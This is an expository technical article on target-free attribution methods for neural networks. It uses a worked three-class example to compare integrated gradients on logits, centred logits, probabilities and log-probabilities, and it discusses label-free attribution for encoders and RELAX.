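# Target-free attribution methods for explaining neural network outputs

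## What attribution methods explain, and why most need a target class

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score. The features might be the pixels of a photograph, the tokens of a sentence or a patient's blood values. A large score means that the feature mattered a lot to the output. Together the scores form an attribution map, which for images people usually draw as a heatmap over the picture. Such maps can expose a model that relies on the wrong evidence. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

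Most attribution methods require the user to first choose a target, which is the output to explain. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, and explaining why "beagle" scored high is different from explaining why "tabby cat" scored low. Target-free methods don't require this choice, though researchers use "target-free" and related terms (label-free, class-independent, distribution-aware) to mean rather different things.

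### A classifier as a function with many outputs

A neural network classifier takes a vector of features $x$ and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^t$, which cancels.

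The model used throughout has three features and three classes, A, B and C, with logits

$$z_A = 2x_1 + x_3, \qquad z_B = 2x_2 + x_3, \qquad z_C = x_3.$$

Feature 1 supports A, feature 2 supports B, and feature 3 raises all three logits equally. At the input (1, 1, 1), the logits are 3, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.468 each for A and B and 0.063 for the third class. At the comparison point, (0, 0, 0), every class has probability one third.

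Two quantities describe such a distribution as a whole. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures how spread out it is: zero when one class has all the probability, and at its maximum when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms that maximum is about 1.099 for three classes, and the example input comes to 0.885. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares one distribution with another:

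$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is 0.213 when $p$ is the prediction at (1, 1, 1) and $q$ is the even three-way split, but 0.327 when the two are swapped. The definition of a method that relies on KL divergence therefore has to specify which distribution comes first.

The last piece of machinery is the derivative. The gradient of one output lists how fast that output changes as each feature changes. Stack the gradients of all the outputs as rows and the result is the Jacobian. For the logits of the example it is

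$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with classes as rows and features as columns. The probabilities have a Jacobian of their own, and its third column is all zeros, because feature 3 moves no probability. Networks compute gradients by a backward pass, which runs from an output back to the input, and each pass handles one number. A full Jacobian therefore costs one pass per output, which is cheap for three classes and expensive for a language model, whose outputs number in the tens of thousands.

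### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the input is a crude attribution map, with the well-known failing that it can be zero for a feature that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the only feature gets no credit for the change from 0 to 1.

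Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradient along the way. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. For a function $F$ with a single output, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's input value minus its baseline value. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at $m$ evenly spaced points, which takes $m$ gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 50 points were more than enough to come within 5 percent of the integral.

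The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the map divides the whole change in the output among the features. Comparing the sum with the true change also checks the arithmetic. With 50 steps, the scores for the probability of A in the three-class example sum to 0.133, and the true change is 0.135.

Completeness alone does not determine the scores, since infinitely many sets of scores have the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues add further axioms. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Any feature that the function ignores must get zero. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same map (implementation invariance). The map of a weighted sum of two functions must be the same weighted sum of their maps (linearity), and features that play interchangeable roles and have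 equal values must get equal scores. They use this last condition to single out the straight line among methods that integrate gradients along a path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept the result but note that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance. Some other methods use the model's gradients to choose the path, and *FRInGe* (2026) starts from a reference distribution over the classes instead of a prescribed baseline input.

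The choice of baseline also affects the attributions. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each feature. From (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. Neither result is an error, because each explains a different change in the input. A black baseline can also cause practical problems. The documentation for Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* implementation describes a classifier that separates night photographs from day ones. Dark pixels equal the black baseline, so they receive zero attribution, even though the classifier presumably relies on darkness to identify night photographs.

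### Where the target enters

The $F$ in the formula has one output, but a classifier has many, so the user must choose which one to explain. Gradient methods need this choice because a gradient is a list of derivatives of one number. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution as finding each feature's contribution to the output of a given target neuron $c$. In Seldon's software, a user whose model has several outputs must supply either a target or a function that selects one. The axioms don't determine which output to choose, because each applies to a single-output function that has already been chosen.

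The choice greatly changes the map. Integrated gradients gives these scores for the three-class example, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0).

| Target | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability A | 0.482 | −0.348 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Probability B | −0.348 | 0.482 | 0 | 0.135 |
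| Probability C | −0.135 | −0.135 | 0 | −0.270 |

Switching the target from A to B reverses the attribution map. Switching from logit A to probability A changes it almost as much. Feature 2, which was irrelevant, now counts against A because it supports the rival class B, and feature 3 loses all its credit.

Feature 3 doesn't affect the predicted probabilities at any input, yet it receives a third of the total in the map for logit A. Deleting $x_3$ from all three formulas leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the map for logit A to (2, 0, 0). In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that, more generally, adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the predictions. They conclude that a single logit, or its gradient, is meaningless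 on its own.

The problem is easy to produce in a real network. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added the same extra term to all the logits of VGG19, an image classifier. The term depended only on the network's activity in the top left corner of the image. The probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM heatmaps for the logits now highlighted the top left corner whatever the picture showed. Heatmaps for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not repair the altered model, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so no error signal passes through the extra term. Nothing in training therefore keeps the shared part of the logits small. However, this was a deliberate attack shown on a handful of pictures, so it provides little evidence of how large the shared part is in ordinary networks.

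One reason people still use logits is that when a model is nearly certain, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input, and their gradients fade towards zero. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) accept this objection for Grad-CAM. They argue that integrated gradients suffers less because it collects gradients along a whole path, and that it should therefore be applied to probabilities. Researchers differ in which output they use. Sarpong and Commey define the function to explain as a class logit, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that integration-based methods did better on logits. Good benchmark scores do not remove the ambiguity about feature 3, though, and anyone comparing two attribution maps should first check which kind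 of output each one explains.

A class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the map for a class probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and each of the other classes' logit maps. But it is still a map for that class, as the rows for A and B in the table show.

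### Three things "target-free" can mean

In the weakest sense, a method is target-free if the software chooses the target class for the user. Seldon's example code, for instance, picks the class with the highest probability. These are predicted-class methods. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call a method class-dependent if its map can change with the class it receives, and class-independent if the map is a function of the input alone. They point out that a predicted-class method technically counts as class-independent, since the predicted class is itself a function of the input.

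Its map still explains only one class. In the three-class example, A and B are tied, and the usual selection function breaks ties by choosing the first class in the list, which is A. The map for A's probability is (0.482, −0.348, 0). A tiny increase in feature 2 makes B the top class. The probabilities barely change, but the scores of features 1 and 2 roughly swap.

Methods that combine signals from all the outputs are target-free in a stronger sense. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) suggest making a map for every class and averaging the maps, weighted by the class probabilities. This removes the need to name a class but still depends on a choice of weights.

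The remaining sense covers methods that explain the predicted distribution itself, by finding which features would change it most or which ones make it sharp or flat. Jethani and colleagues use the term "distribution-aware" for class-independent methods that disturb the input, typically by removing features, and score features by how far the predicted distribution moves. Gradient methods can also explain the distribution. They still need one number to differentiate, but it can be the entropy or a divergence between two predictions instead of a class score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the KL divergence is at its minimum at the unchanged input, so its gradient there is zero for every feature and the useful information is in its curvature. Liu and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method used the full distribution. The distribution-aware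 methods of 2023 did, so that claim can hold at most for gradient methods.

### Where a single target falls short

An encoder turns an input into a representation, a list of internal numbers that other software uses for clustering or search. These numbers don't correspond to anything the user knows, so choosing one to explain would be arbitrary. Crabbé and van der Schaar contrast encoders with a model of prostate cancer that predicts the risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask about either risk, or about the difference between them.

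A map for the predicted class can also mislead when a classifier's prediction is close. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that puts a patient's risk of dying at 52 percent, and a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes. Highlighting based on a predicted-class map can omit evidence against death that would have helped the clinician decide on care. The same problem appears in the three-class example, where feature 1 has the highest score on the map for A. Keeping only feature 1 and setting the others to zero raises the model's probability for A from 0.468 to 0.787. Jethani and colleagues prove that maps for a chosen class can mislead in this way. How much this matters depends on the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that when one class has nearly all the probability, their weighted average reduces to the ordinary map for that class.

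Text generation has both problems, because the set of possible outputs is huge and often no single one is right. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from" and asked why it continued with "barking". Standard methods usually gave the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb was "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig's method explains why the model predicted one word rather than another, and it identifies "dog" as the reason for "barking" over "crying". This contrastive question is more specific, but it requires the user to choose both a target and an alternative.

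In translation, it may be unclear which word to choose as the target. Liu and colleagues had a model translate a line of Dante that has no word-for-word English equivalent, and the probability spread over several openings, each of which would lead to a different phrasing. An attribution map for the most probable word explains only one of these openings, and the choice of that one is more or less arbitrary. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) makes a related criticism in medical imaging, that attribution maps do not always show how the whole predicted distribution changes with the input.

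### Deletion and insertion tests

To check whether a map matches what the model relies on, researchers mostly remove features and watch the output. A deletion test replaces features with baseline values, highest score first, and records the target's probability after each step. A good map makes it fall fast, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, and there a large area is better. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) turns a deletion run into one number, the average drop from the starting value:

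$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals and $f$ is the tracked output; researchers then average over many inputs, and higher is better. In the three-class example, the map for probability A removes feature 1, then 3, then 2. The probability of A goes from 0.468 to 0.107, stays there, and ends at 0.333, for an AOPC of 0.215. The map for logit A ranks the features in the same order and so earns exactly the same score, although the two maps disagree about feature 3. Tracking the logit would hide the problem further, because removing feature 3 would then seem to cost a full point; Srinivas and Fleuret advise testers to track probabilities or accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues object to such tests more broadly: an image with pixels knocked out may look like nothing the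 network met in training, and the score may drop for that reason alone. And since the usual versions track the probability of one class, they favour maps made for that class.

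## Adding up all the outputs: what cancels and what remains

Running integrated gradients once per output gives a table of scores with one row per class and one column per feature, like the earlier table for the three-class example. Completeness, as Ancona and colleagues state it, constrains each row separately but not the columns.

An attribution map has only one score per feature, so a method that uses the whole table has to turn each column into a single number. The simplest way is to add up the column, perhaps with a weight $w_c$ for each class:

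$$S_i = \sum_c w_c\, \mathrm{IG}_i^{(c)}(x)$$

Because integrated gradients is linear, $S$ is also the map of a single function, the weighted sum of the outputs, and is complete for that function. If the weights are fixed, computing $S$ takes no more work than computing the map for one class, since a single backward pass can start from the weighted sum. Whether the map is useful depends on what the weighted sum measures.

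### Probabilities cancel

With equal weights, the sum of the probabilities is 1 at every input, so its gradient is zero everywhere and every feature gets a score of zero. In the three-class example, feature 1 scores 0.482, −0.348 and −0.135 for the three probabilities, and these sum to zero apart from rounding.

The derivative of the softmax function shows where the cancellation happens. Lerma and Lucas write it as

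$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = p_c(\delta_{ck} - p_k)$$

where $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $c$ and $k$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Summing over $c$ gives $p_k - p_k = 0$. When one logit rises, its own class gains exactly as much probability as the other classes lose. The result holds for any network, baseline or path. It also holds for methods that remove a feature and record the change in each probability, because those changes sum to zero too.

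Adding the same constant to every weight therefore does not change a weighted sum of probability maps. In the example, weights of (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) give the same map, so explaining why A is likely is the same as explaining why B and C together are unlikely.

Plain addition can work when the outputs don't have to sum to a fixed total. The genomics model seq2PRINT takes a DNA sequence and predicts a "footprint" score for each position and scale. To get a single map, *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* adds up the footprint scores in a region and explains the total. *ChromBPNet* describes another DNA model, one part of which outputs a vector of probabilities, and weights the contribution scores for each entry in that vector.

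### Logits keep a part that the prediction ignores

The three logit maps of the example, (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1), sum to (2, 2, 3). Feature 3 gets the highest score even though it never affects the predicted probabilities.

More generally, suppose every logit includes the same term $g(x)$. Each row of the table then includes the map of $g$, and the sum over $C$ classes includes it $C$ times. If the example had a thousand classes instead of three, and feature 3 still raised every logit by 1, feature 3 would score 1,000 and feature 1 would still score 2. Dividing by the number of classes would change the scale but not the ranking.

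Srinivas and Fleuret prove their result about adding such a function through the training loss for class $i$, which is minus the log of its probability. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla z_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j.$$

Adding $g$ to all the logits adds $-\nabla g + \sum_j p_j \nabla g$, which is zero for any $g$ because the probabilities sum to one.

This leaves unexplained why the logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of the data. If the exponential of a logit is proportional to the joint density of an image and a class, the logit's gradient shows how to make the image more typical of that class. On this reading, the sum of the exponentials measures how typical the image is, whatever its class.

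They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training one network whose implied density fitted the data better than an ordinary network's and another whose density fitted it worse. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured the accuracy. The better-fitting network's gradients identified irrelevant pixels more reliably than the ordinary network's, and the worse-fitting network's gradients did worst. The order was the same when all three sets of gradients were used to explain the ordinary network, so the better-fitting network's gradients explained it better than its own did. The better-fitting network classified images less accurately than the ordinary one, at 72.2 percent against 78.0 percent.

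These results support the view that logit gradients carry information about the data as well as the classification. They do not isolate $g$, since retraining changes the whole network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, but they also warn that loss gradients can mislead. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss hardly changes its value but can greatly change its gradient.

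### Centring and contrast

One repair is to subtract the average logit from every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and removes whatever the logits have in common. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposes it for DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explain. The correction applies to the weights $w_{xc}$ that connect a neuron $x$ to the logits of the $n$ classes:

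$$\bar w_{xc} = w_{xc} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} w_{xk}$$

After centring, a neuron that feeds every class equally contributes nothing. In the three-class example, the centred maps are (1.333, −0.667, 0) for A, (−0.667, 1.333, 0) for B and (−0.667, −0.667, 0) for C. Feature 3 now has zero attribution in every map, and each map is complete for its centred logit. Centring improves the map for each class, but adding the maps together gives zero for every feature, because deviations from an average always sum to zero.

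Unequal weights avoid this, but $g$ disappears only if the weights sum to zero, because a weighted sum of logit maps contains the map of $g$ multiplied by the sum of the weights. Some classes must therefore have negative weights.

Contrastive methods have such weights. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments by Wang and Wang (2022) that compare the ordinary map for a target class with three contrasts. The mean contrast subtracts an average of the other classes' maps, and the max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest rival. The weighted contrast subtracts an average in which likelier rivals count for more:

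$$\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

For plain gradients, this is the map for the target's probability, up to a positive factor. None of the three contrasts is target-free, but the experiments show how much the weights matter.

In nine pretrained image classifiers, Eriksson and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of the map. Following the ordinary map or the mean contrast raised the target's logit, while following the max or weighted contrast raised its probability and the accuracy. So raising a logit is different from changing a prediction, even in networks that haven't been altered to show the difference.

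A second experiment used a classifier of 200 bird species. Mean-contrast heatmaps looked almost identical to ordinary logit heatmaps, which Eriksson and colleagues attribute to the tiny factor that multiplies each subtracted map. But a component common to all 200 logits would survive the averaging at full strength, so the similarity suggests that this network had little of it, at least in the four images shown. The logit maps for the two most likely species did look much alike, however, and the weighted contrast made them nearly opposite.

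The weighted maps also identified regions with more effect on the choice between those two species. On images where the second species had a probability above 0.1, its average share of the pair's combined probability was 0.288. Blurring everything except the regions that were positive in its ordinary Grad-CAM map raised this share to 0.461, and doing the same with its weighted map raised it to 0.759.

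In a target-free method, the user doesn't choose which class counts positively. The method can instead weight the outputs by the model's own activations, as label-free attribution does.

### Absolute values and squares

Removing the signs before adding also prevents the cancellation. The table compares the options for the three-class example, and each cell lists the scores for features 1, 2 and 3.

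| Output explained | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 3) | (4, 4, 3) |
| Centred logits | (0, 0, 0) | (2.667, 2.667, 0) | (2.667, 2.667, 0) |
| Probabilities | (0, 0, 0) | (0.965, 0.965, 0) | (0.372, 0.372, 0) |

Absolute values and squares do nothing about the shared part of the logits, so feature 3 keeps its credit in the top row. They work only on outputs that are already free of it. (The two equal entries for centred logits are a coincidence of this example.)

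For probabilities, gains and losses balance in every column, so half of the absolute sum is the amount of probability that the feature moved from some classes to others. Feature 1 moved 0.482 to A, of which 0.348 came from B and 0.135 from C.

Summing the squares of the changes, rather than their absolute values, gives more weight to changes concentrated in a few classes. Suppose one feature moves 0.3 of probability from one class to a single other class, while another feature moves 0.3 from one class to a hundred others equally. Both have an absolute sum of 0.6, but the sums of squares are 0.18 and about 0.09. Squares therefore suit a user who cares about the most likely classes, whereas absolute values also register a small change spread over many unlikely ones.

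Both repairs discard the direction of the effect, so features 1 and 2 get the same score even though one supports A and the other supports B. Ancona and colleagues leave absolute gradients out of their comparison of attribution methods because taking absolute values hides whether evidence is positive or negative. Adding up magnitudes also makes a map less specific to any one class.

Some methods lose little by ignoring the sign. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to respond to a planted trigger, so they knew which pixels caused the prediction. Plain gradient methods did better with absolute scores on all three datasets. Methods that integrate gradients depended less on absolute values, especially on darker images. But Yang and colleagues took absolute values within one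 class's map, so their result is only indirect evidence about adding magnitudes across classes.

The absolute scores also lose completeness. In the example, they sum to 1.930, while the absolute changes in the three probabilities sum to 0.540. We can no longer read the scores as shares of a total, or check the arithmetic by comparing their sum with the change in the output.

The method also takes more computation, because it needs every row of the table before it can remove the signs. With a thousand classes and 50 steps along the path, that means 50,000 backward passes instead of 50. If the signs are removed by squaring, the sum can be estimated with less computation by giving each output a random sign, computing the map of the signed total and squaring its scores. The average over many random choices of signs approaches the sum of squares, and each choice takes as much computation as one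 ordinary map.

An attribution can also keep the direction of a feature's effect by using a vector instead of a single number. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature a vector that describes how it moves the whole distribution. The method applies Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, to logarithms of ratios between probabilities. Any shared part of the logits cancels in these ratios. The vectors add up exactly to the change from the average prediction to the actual one, and Noé and colleagues prove that no other choice satisfies this condition together with linearity and symmetry.

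The length of a vector then serves as an unsigned score. For a flower that their model classified by species, petal width scored 1.27, petal length 1.02, sepal width 0.36 and sepal length 0.28. Petal length had almost no effect for or against *virginica*, one of the three species, a fact visible in its vector but not in its score.

In the three-class example, with missing features set to zero, features 1 and 2 each get a vector of length 1.633, the square root of the 2.667 in the table for squared centred logits. The two vectors point 120 degrees apart, so their sum also has length 1.633, half the total of their separate lengths. Completeness therefore holds for the vectors but not for their lengths. Noé and colleagues demonstrate the method only on small problems. The computation grows with the number of features, and their algorithm assumes that the features are independent.

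### Log-probabilities

Taking logarithms of the probabilities removes the shared part of the logits without forcing the outputs to sum to a constant. For a single class at a single point, using log-probabilities instead of probabilities changes little, because the gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities with Grad-CAM and a related method and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference from probabilities.

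The integrated-gradients maps for the three log-probabilities do not cancel when added with equal weights; they sum to (−0.490, −0.490, 0). The total, −0.980, is minus three times the KL divergence of 0.327 from the uniform distribution to the prediction, so the summed map attributes the prediction's distance from uniform to the inputs. The sum is very sensitive to unlikely classes, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

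Weighting each class by its predicted probability would reduce that sensitivity, but for gradients the cancellation then returns:

$$\sum_c p_c \nabla \log p_c = \sum_c \nabla p_c = 0$$

For feature 1 at the input (1, 1, 1), the derivatives of the three log-probabilities are 1.063, −0.937 and −0.937. Weighted by the probabilities 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, these derivatives average to zero and their squares average to 0.996. Feature 2 has the same averages by symmetry. Feature 3 gets zero because its derivative is zero for every class. These averaged squares are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to small changes in the input.

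## Weighting outputs by their own activation: label-free attribution

A weighted sum of attribution maps can use the model's own outputs as weights. For classifiers, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest weighting each class's map by its predicted probability. They apply the same formula to encoders, whose outputs have no labels.

### One auxiliary function instead of many maps

If $f_c$ is the output for class $c$, the score of feature $i$ is

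$$b_i(x) = \sum_c f_c(x)\, \mathrm{IG}_i^{(c)}(x).$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar suspect that earlier work did not use this score because of the cost of a separate run for each class. But the weights $f_c(x)$ are fixed once the network has processed the input, so a single run on the weighted sum of the outputs is enough. They call this sum the auxiliary function:

$$g_x(\tilde x) = \sum_c f_c(x)\, f_c(\tilde x) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde x) \rangle$$

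Here $x$ is the input to explain and $\tilde x$ is any other point, such as a step on the path from the baseline. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the products. If the outputs are probabilities, $g_x(\tilde x)$ is the chance that a class drawn from the prediction at $x$ matches a class drawn independently from the prediction at $\tilde x$.

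To use the method, one runs the network on $x$, stores the output vector, and gives the attribution software a wrapper that returns the inner product of the stored vector with the output at any other point. The stored vector must stay constant while the software takes derivatives. The wrapper also works with other linear methods, including plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random, slightly noisy points between the baseline and the input. The shortcut fails for Grad-CAM, which is not linear because its last step sets negative values to zero.

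The weights in the formula need not be probabilities. For an encoder, each unit's activation becomes its weight. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that this makes sense because activation functions such as ReLU output zero for an inactive unit, which then drops out of the sum, while more active units count for more. Some encoders, including one they test, have no such function at the end, so their units can be negative. A unit at −3 has a weight of −3, and a feature that pushed it down gets positive credit. The method therefore gives features positive credit for moving units away from zero, which assumes that zero means "inactive".

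### Completeness and invariance

Integrated gradients is complete for any function with a single output, and $g_x$ is such a function. The scores therefore add up to

$$\sum_i b_i(x) = g_x(x) - g_x(x') = \|f(x)\|^2 - \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle,$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $\|f(x)\|^2$ is the squared length of the output vector. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this label-free completeness, and describe the last term as a constant. With integrated gradients it generally varies with $x$, so two inputs with equally long representations can have different totals.

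They also prove that the map stays the same under any orthogonal transformation of the representation, meaning any rotation, reflection or reordering of the units. Such transformations preserve inner products, so $g_x$ and its map do not change, although a map for a single unit would. This is useful for encoders because two encoders that differ only by a rotation have the same distances and angles between their representations, and it would be odd to explain them differently.

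### The three-class example

The choice of output space decides whether feature 3, which never affects the predictions, gets credit.

| Output | Weights for A, B, C | Scores for features 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (3, 3, 1) | (6, 6, 7) | 19 |
| Centred logits | (0.667, 0.667, −1.333) | (1.333, 1.333, 0) | 2.667 |
| Probabilities | (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) | (0.055, 0.055, 0) | 0.109 |

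With logits, feature 3 ranks first because it raises all three and all three weights are positive. The scores also depend on any constant added to every logit. Adding 10 leaves the predictions and each class's map unchanged, but the weights become (13, 13, 11) and the scores (26, 26, 37). Subtracting 3 instead gives scores of (0, 0, −2), so the two features that determine the prediction score 0. Using $f(x) - f(x')$ as the weights would remove this dependence, though feature 3 would still score 7.

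The scores for probabilities are small for a different reason. Let $v_i$ be the vector of scores that feature $i$ gets across all the outputs. By completeness, $f(x)$ is $f(x')$ plus the sum of these vectors, so

$$b_i = \langle v_i, f(x')\rangle + \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle.$$

The middle term is the sum of squares from the previous section, and the last term measures whether the other features push the outputs in the same direction. For probabilities, the first term is zero because the baseline prediction is uniform. Feature 1's score is then 0.055, which is 0.372 from its own effect minus 0.317 from the opposing effect of feature 2. A feature with a large effect on the prediction can therefore score near zero if another feature pushes the outputs in the opposite direction.

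With two classes, weighting by probability only rescales the predicted-class map. The maps for the two probabilities are exact opposites, so weighting them by $p$ and $1 - p$ and adding them gives $2p - 1$ times the map for the more likely class, where $p$ is that class's probability. For a patient with a 52 percent risk of dying, every score shrinks to 4 percent of its size and the ranking stays the same. At 50 percent, every score is zero, even though Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest the weighting partly because it accounts for every class when the probabilities are balanced.

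### Experiments on encoders

To check that high-scoring features matter to an encoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced them with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. They used three encoders:

- a four-unit encoder for handwritten digits (MNIST), from an autoencoder that learned to remove noise from images, with a black image as the baseline;
- a 64-unit encoder for heartbeat recordings of 140 time steps, which learned from 2,919 normal heartbeats, with the average normal heartbeat as the baseline;
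- a 512-unit encoder for small photographs (CIFAR-10), trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give altered copies of an image similar representations, with a blurred copy of the image as the baseline.

In all three, replacing the few highest-scoring features moved the representation sharply, and further replacements had less effect. The shift was much larger than for randomly chosen features, and integrated gradients did better than the other attribution methods. For the digits, removing the top pixels from the dataset and training a new autoencoder on what remained increased the error more than doing the same with random pixels.

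The results show that the wrapper finds features that matter to the representation. They are weaker evidence for using activations as weights, since every method tested used those weights and the only other comparison was with chance. The test also shares an assumption with the method, because a unit with large values can dominate both the method's inner product and the distance the representation moves in the test.

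Another experiment compared encoders trained on the digits to reproduce the image, remove noise, fill in missing pixels, or classify. The correlations between their label-free maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, which Crabbé and van der Schaar liken to the agreement between two people's eye movements over the same picture. The classifier's maps correlated with those of the other encoders at 0.44, 0.40 and 0.32, about as well as the others correlated among themselves, so training with labels did not set it apart. The experiment did not compare encoders trained on the same task from different random starts. Their maps might also disagree, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the task.

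Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested whether combining the units discards useful information. They used disentangled variational autoencoders, whose training encourages each unit to track one property of the image, such as position or size. They trained 120 on the digits and 120 on simple shapes (dSprites), then made a separate map for each unit. If units with separate roles depended on separate parts of the image, stronger disentanglement should make their maps less alike. As disentanglement strength increased, the correlation between maps fell only slightly for the digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) and rose for the shapes (0.43). Even in the models whose maps overlapped least, a unit might respond to one image but not to a similar one, or its map might shift from the inside of a square to its edges.

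Their conclusion that the weighted sum loses nothing interpretable goes a little too far. Their own explanation for the shapes is that position and size can both be read from the edges, so two units can have different roles but the same map. Separate maps would not reveal those roles, but this is a limit of attribution maps and doesn't show that the units have no individual meaning.

### Comparing directions instead of activations

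The inner product is an imperfect measure of similarity, because it need not be highest at the input itself. In the three-class example with probabilities, $g_x$ is 0.443 at the input but would be 0.468 at a point where the model was certain of A, even though the prediction there is very different. The gradient of $g_x$ at the input is half the gradient of the squared length of $f(x)$. The plain-gradient version of the method therefore gives every feature a score of zero when a model scales its outputs to length one, as many embedding models do. Integrated gradients avoids this because it also includes gradients at points away from the input.

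Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It depends only on direction and reaches its maximum of 1 at the input. RELAX needs no gradients. It hides random parts of an image, computes the similarity $s$ between the new representation and the original one, and scores each pixel by the average similarity over the masks that leave it visible:

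$$R_i = \frac{\sum_n M_i^{(n)} s^{(n)}}{\sum_n M_i^{(n)}}$$

where $M_i^{(n)}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 if it hides it, with values in between where the edge of a mask is soft.

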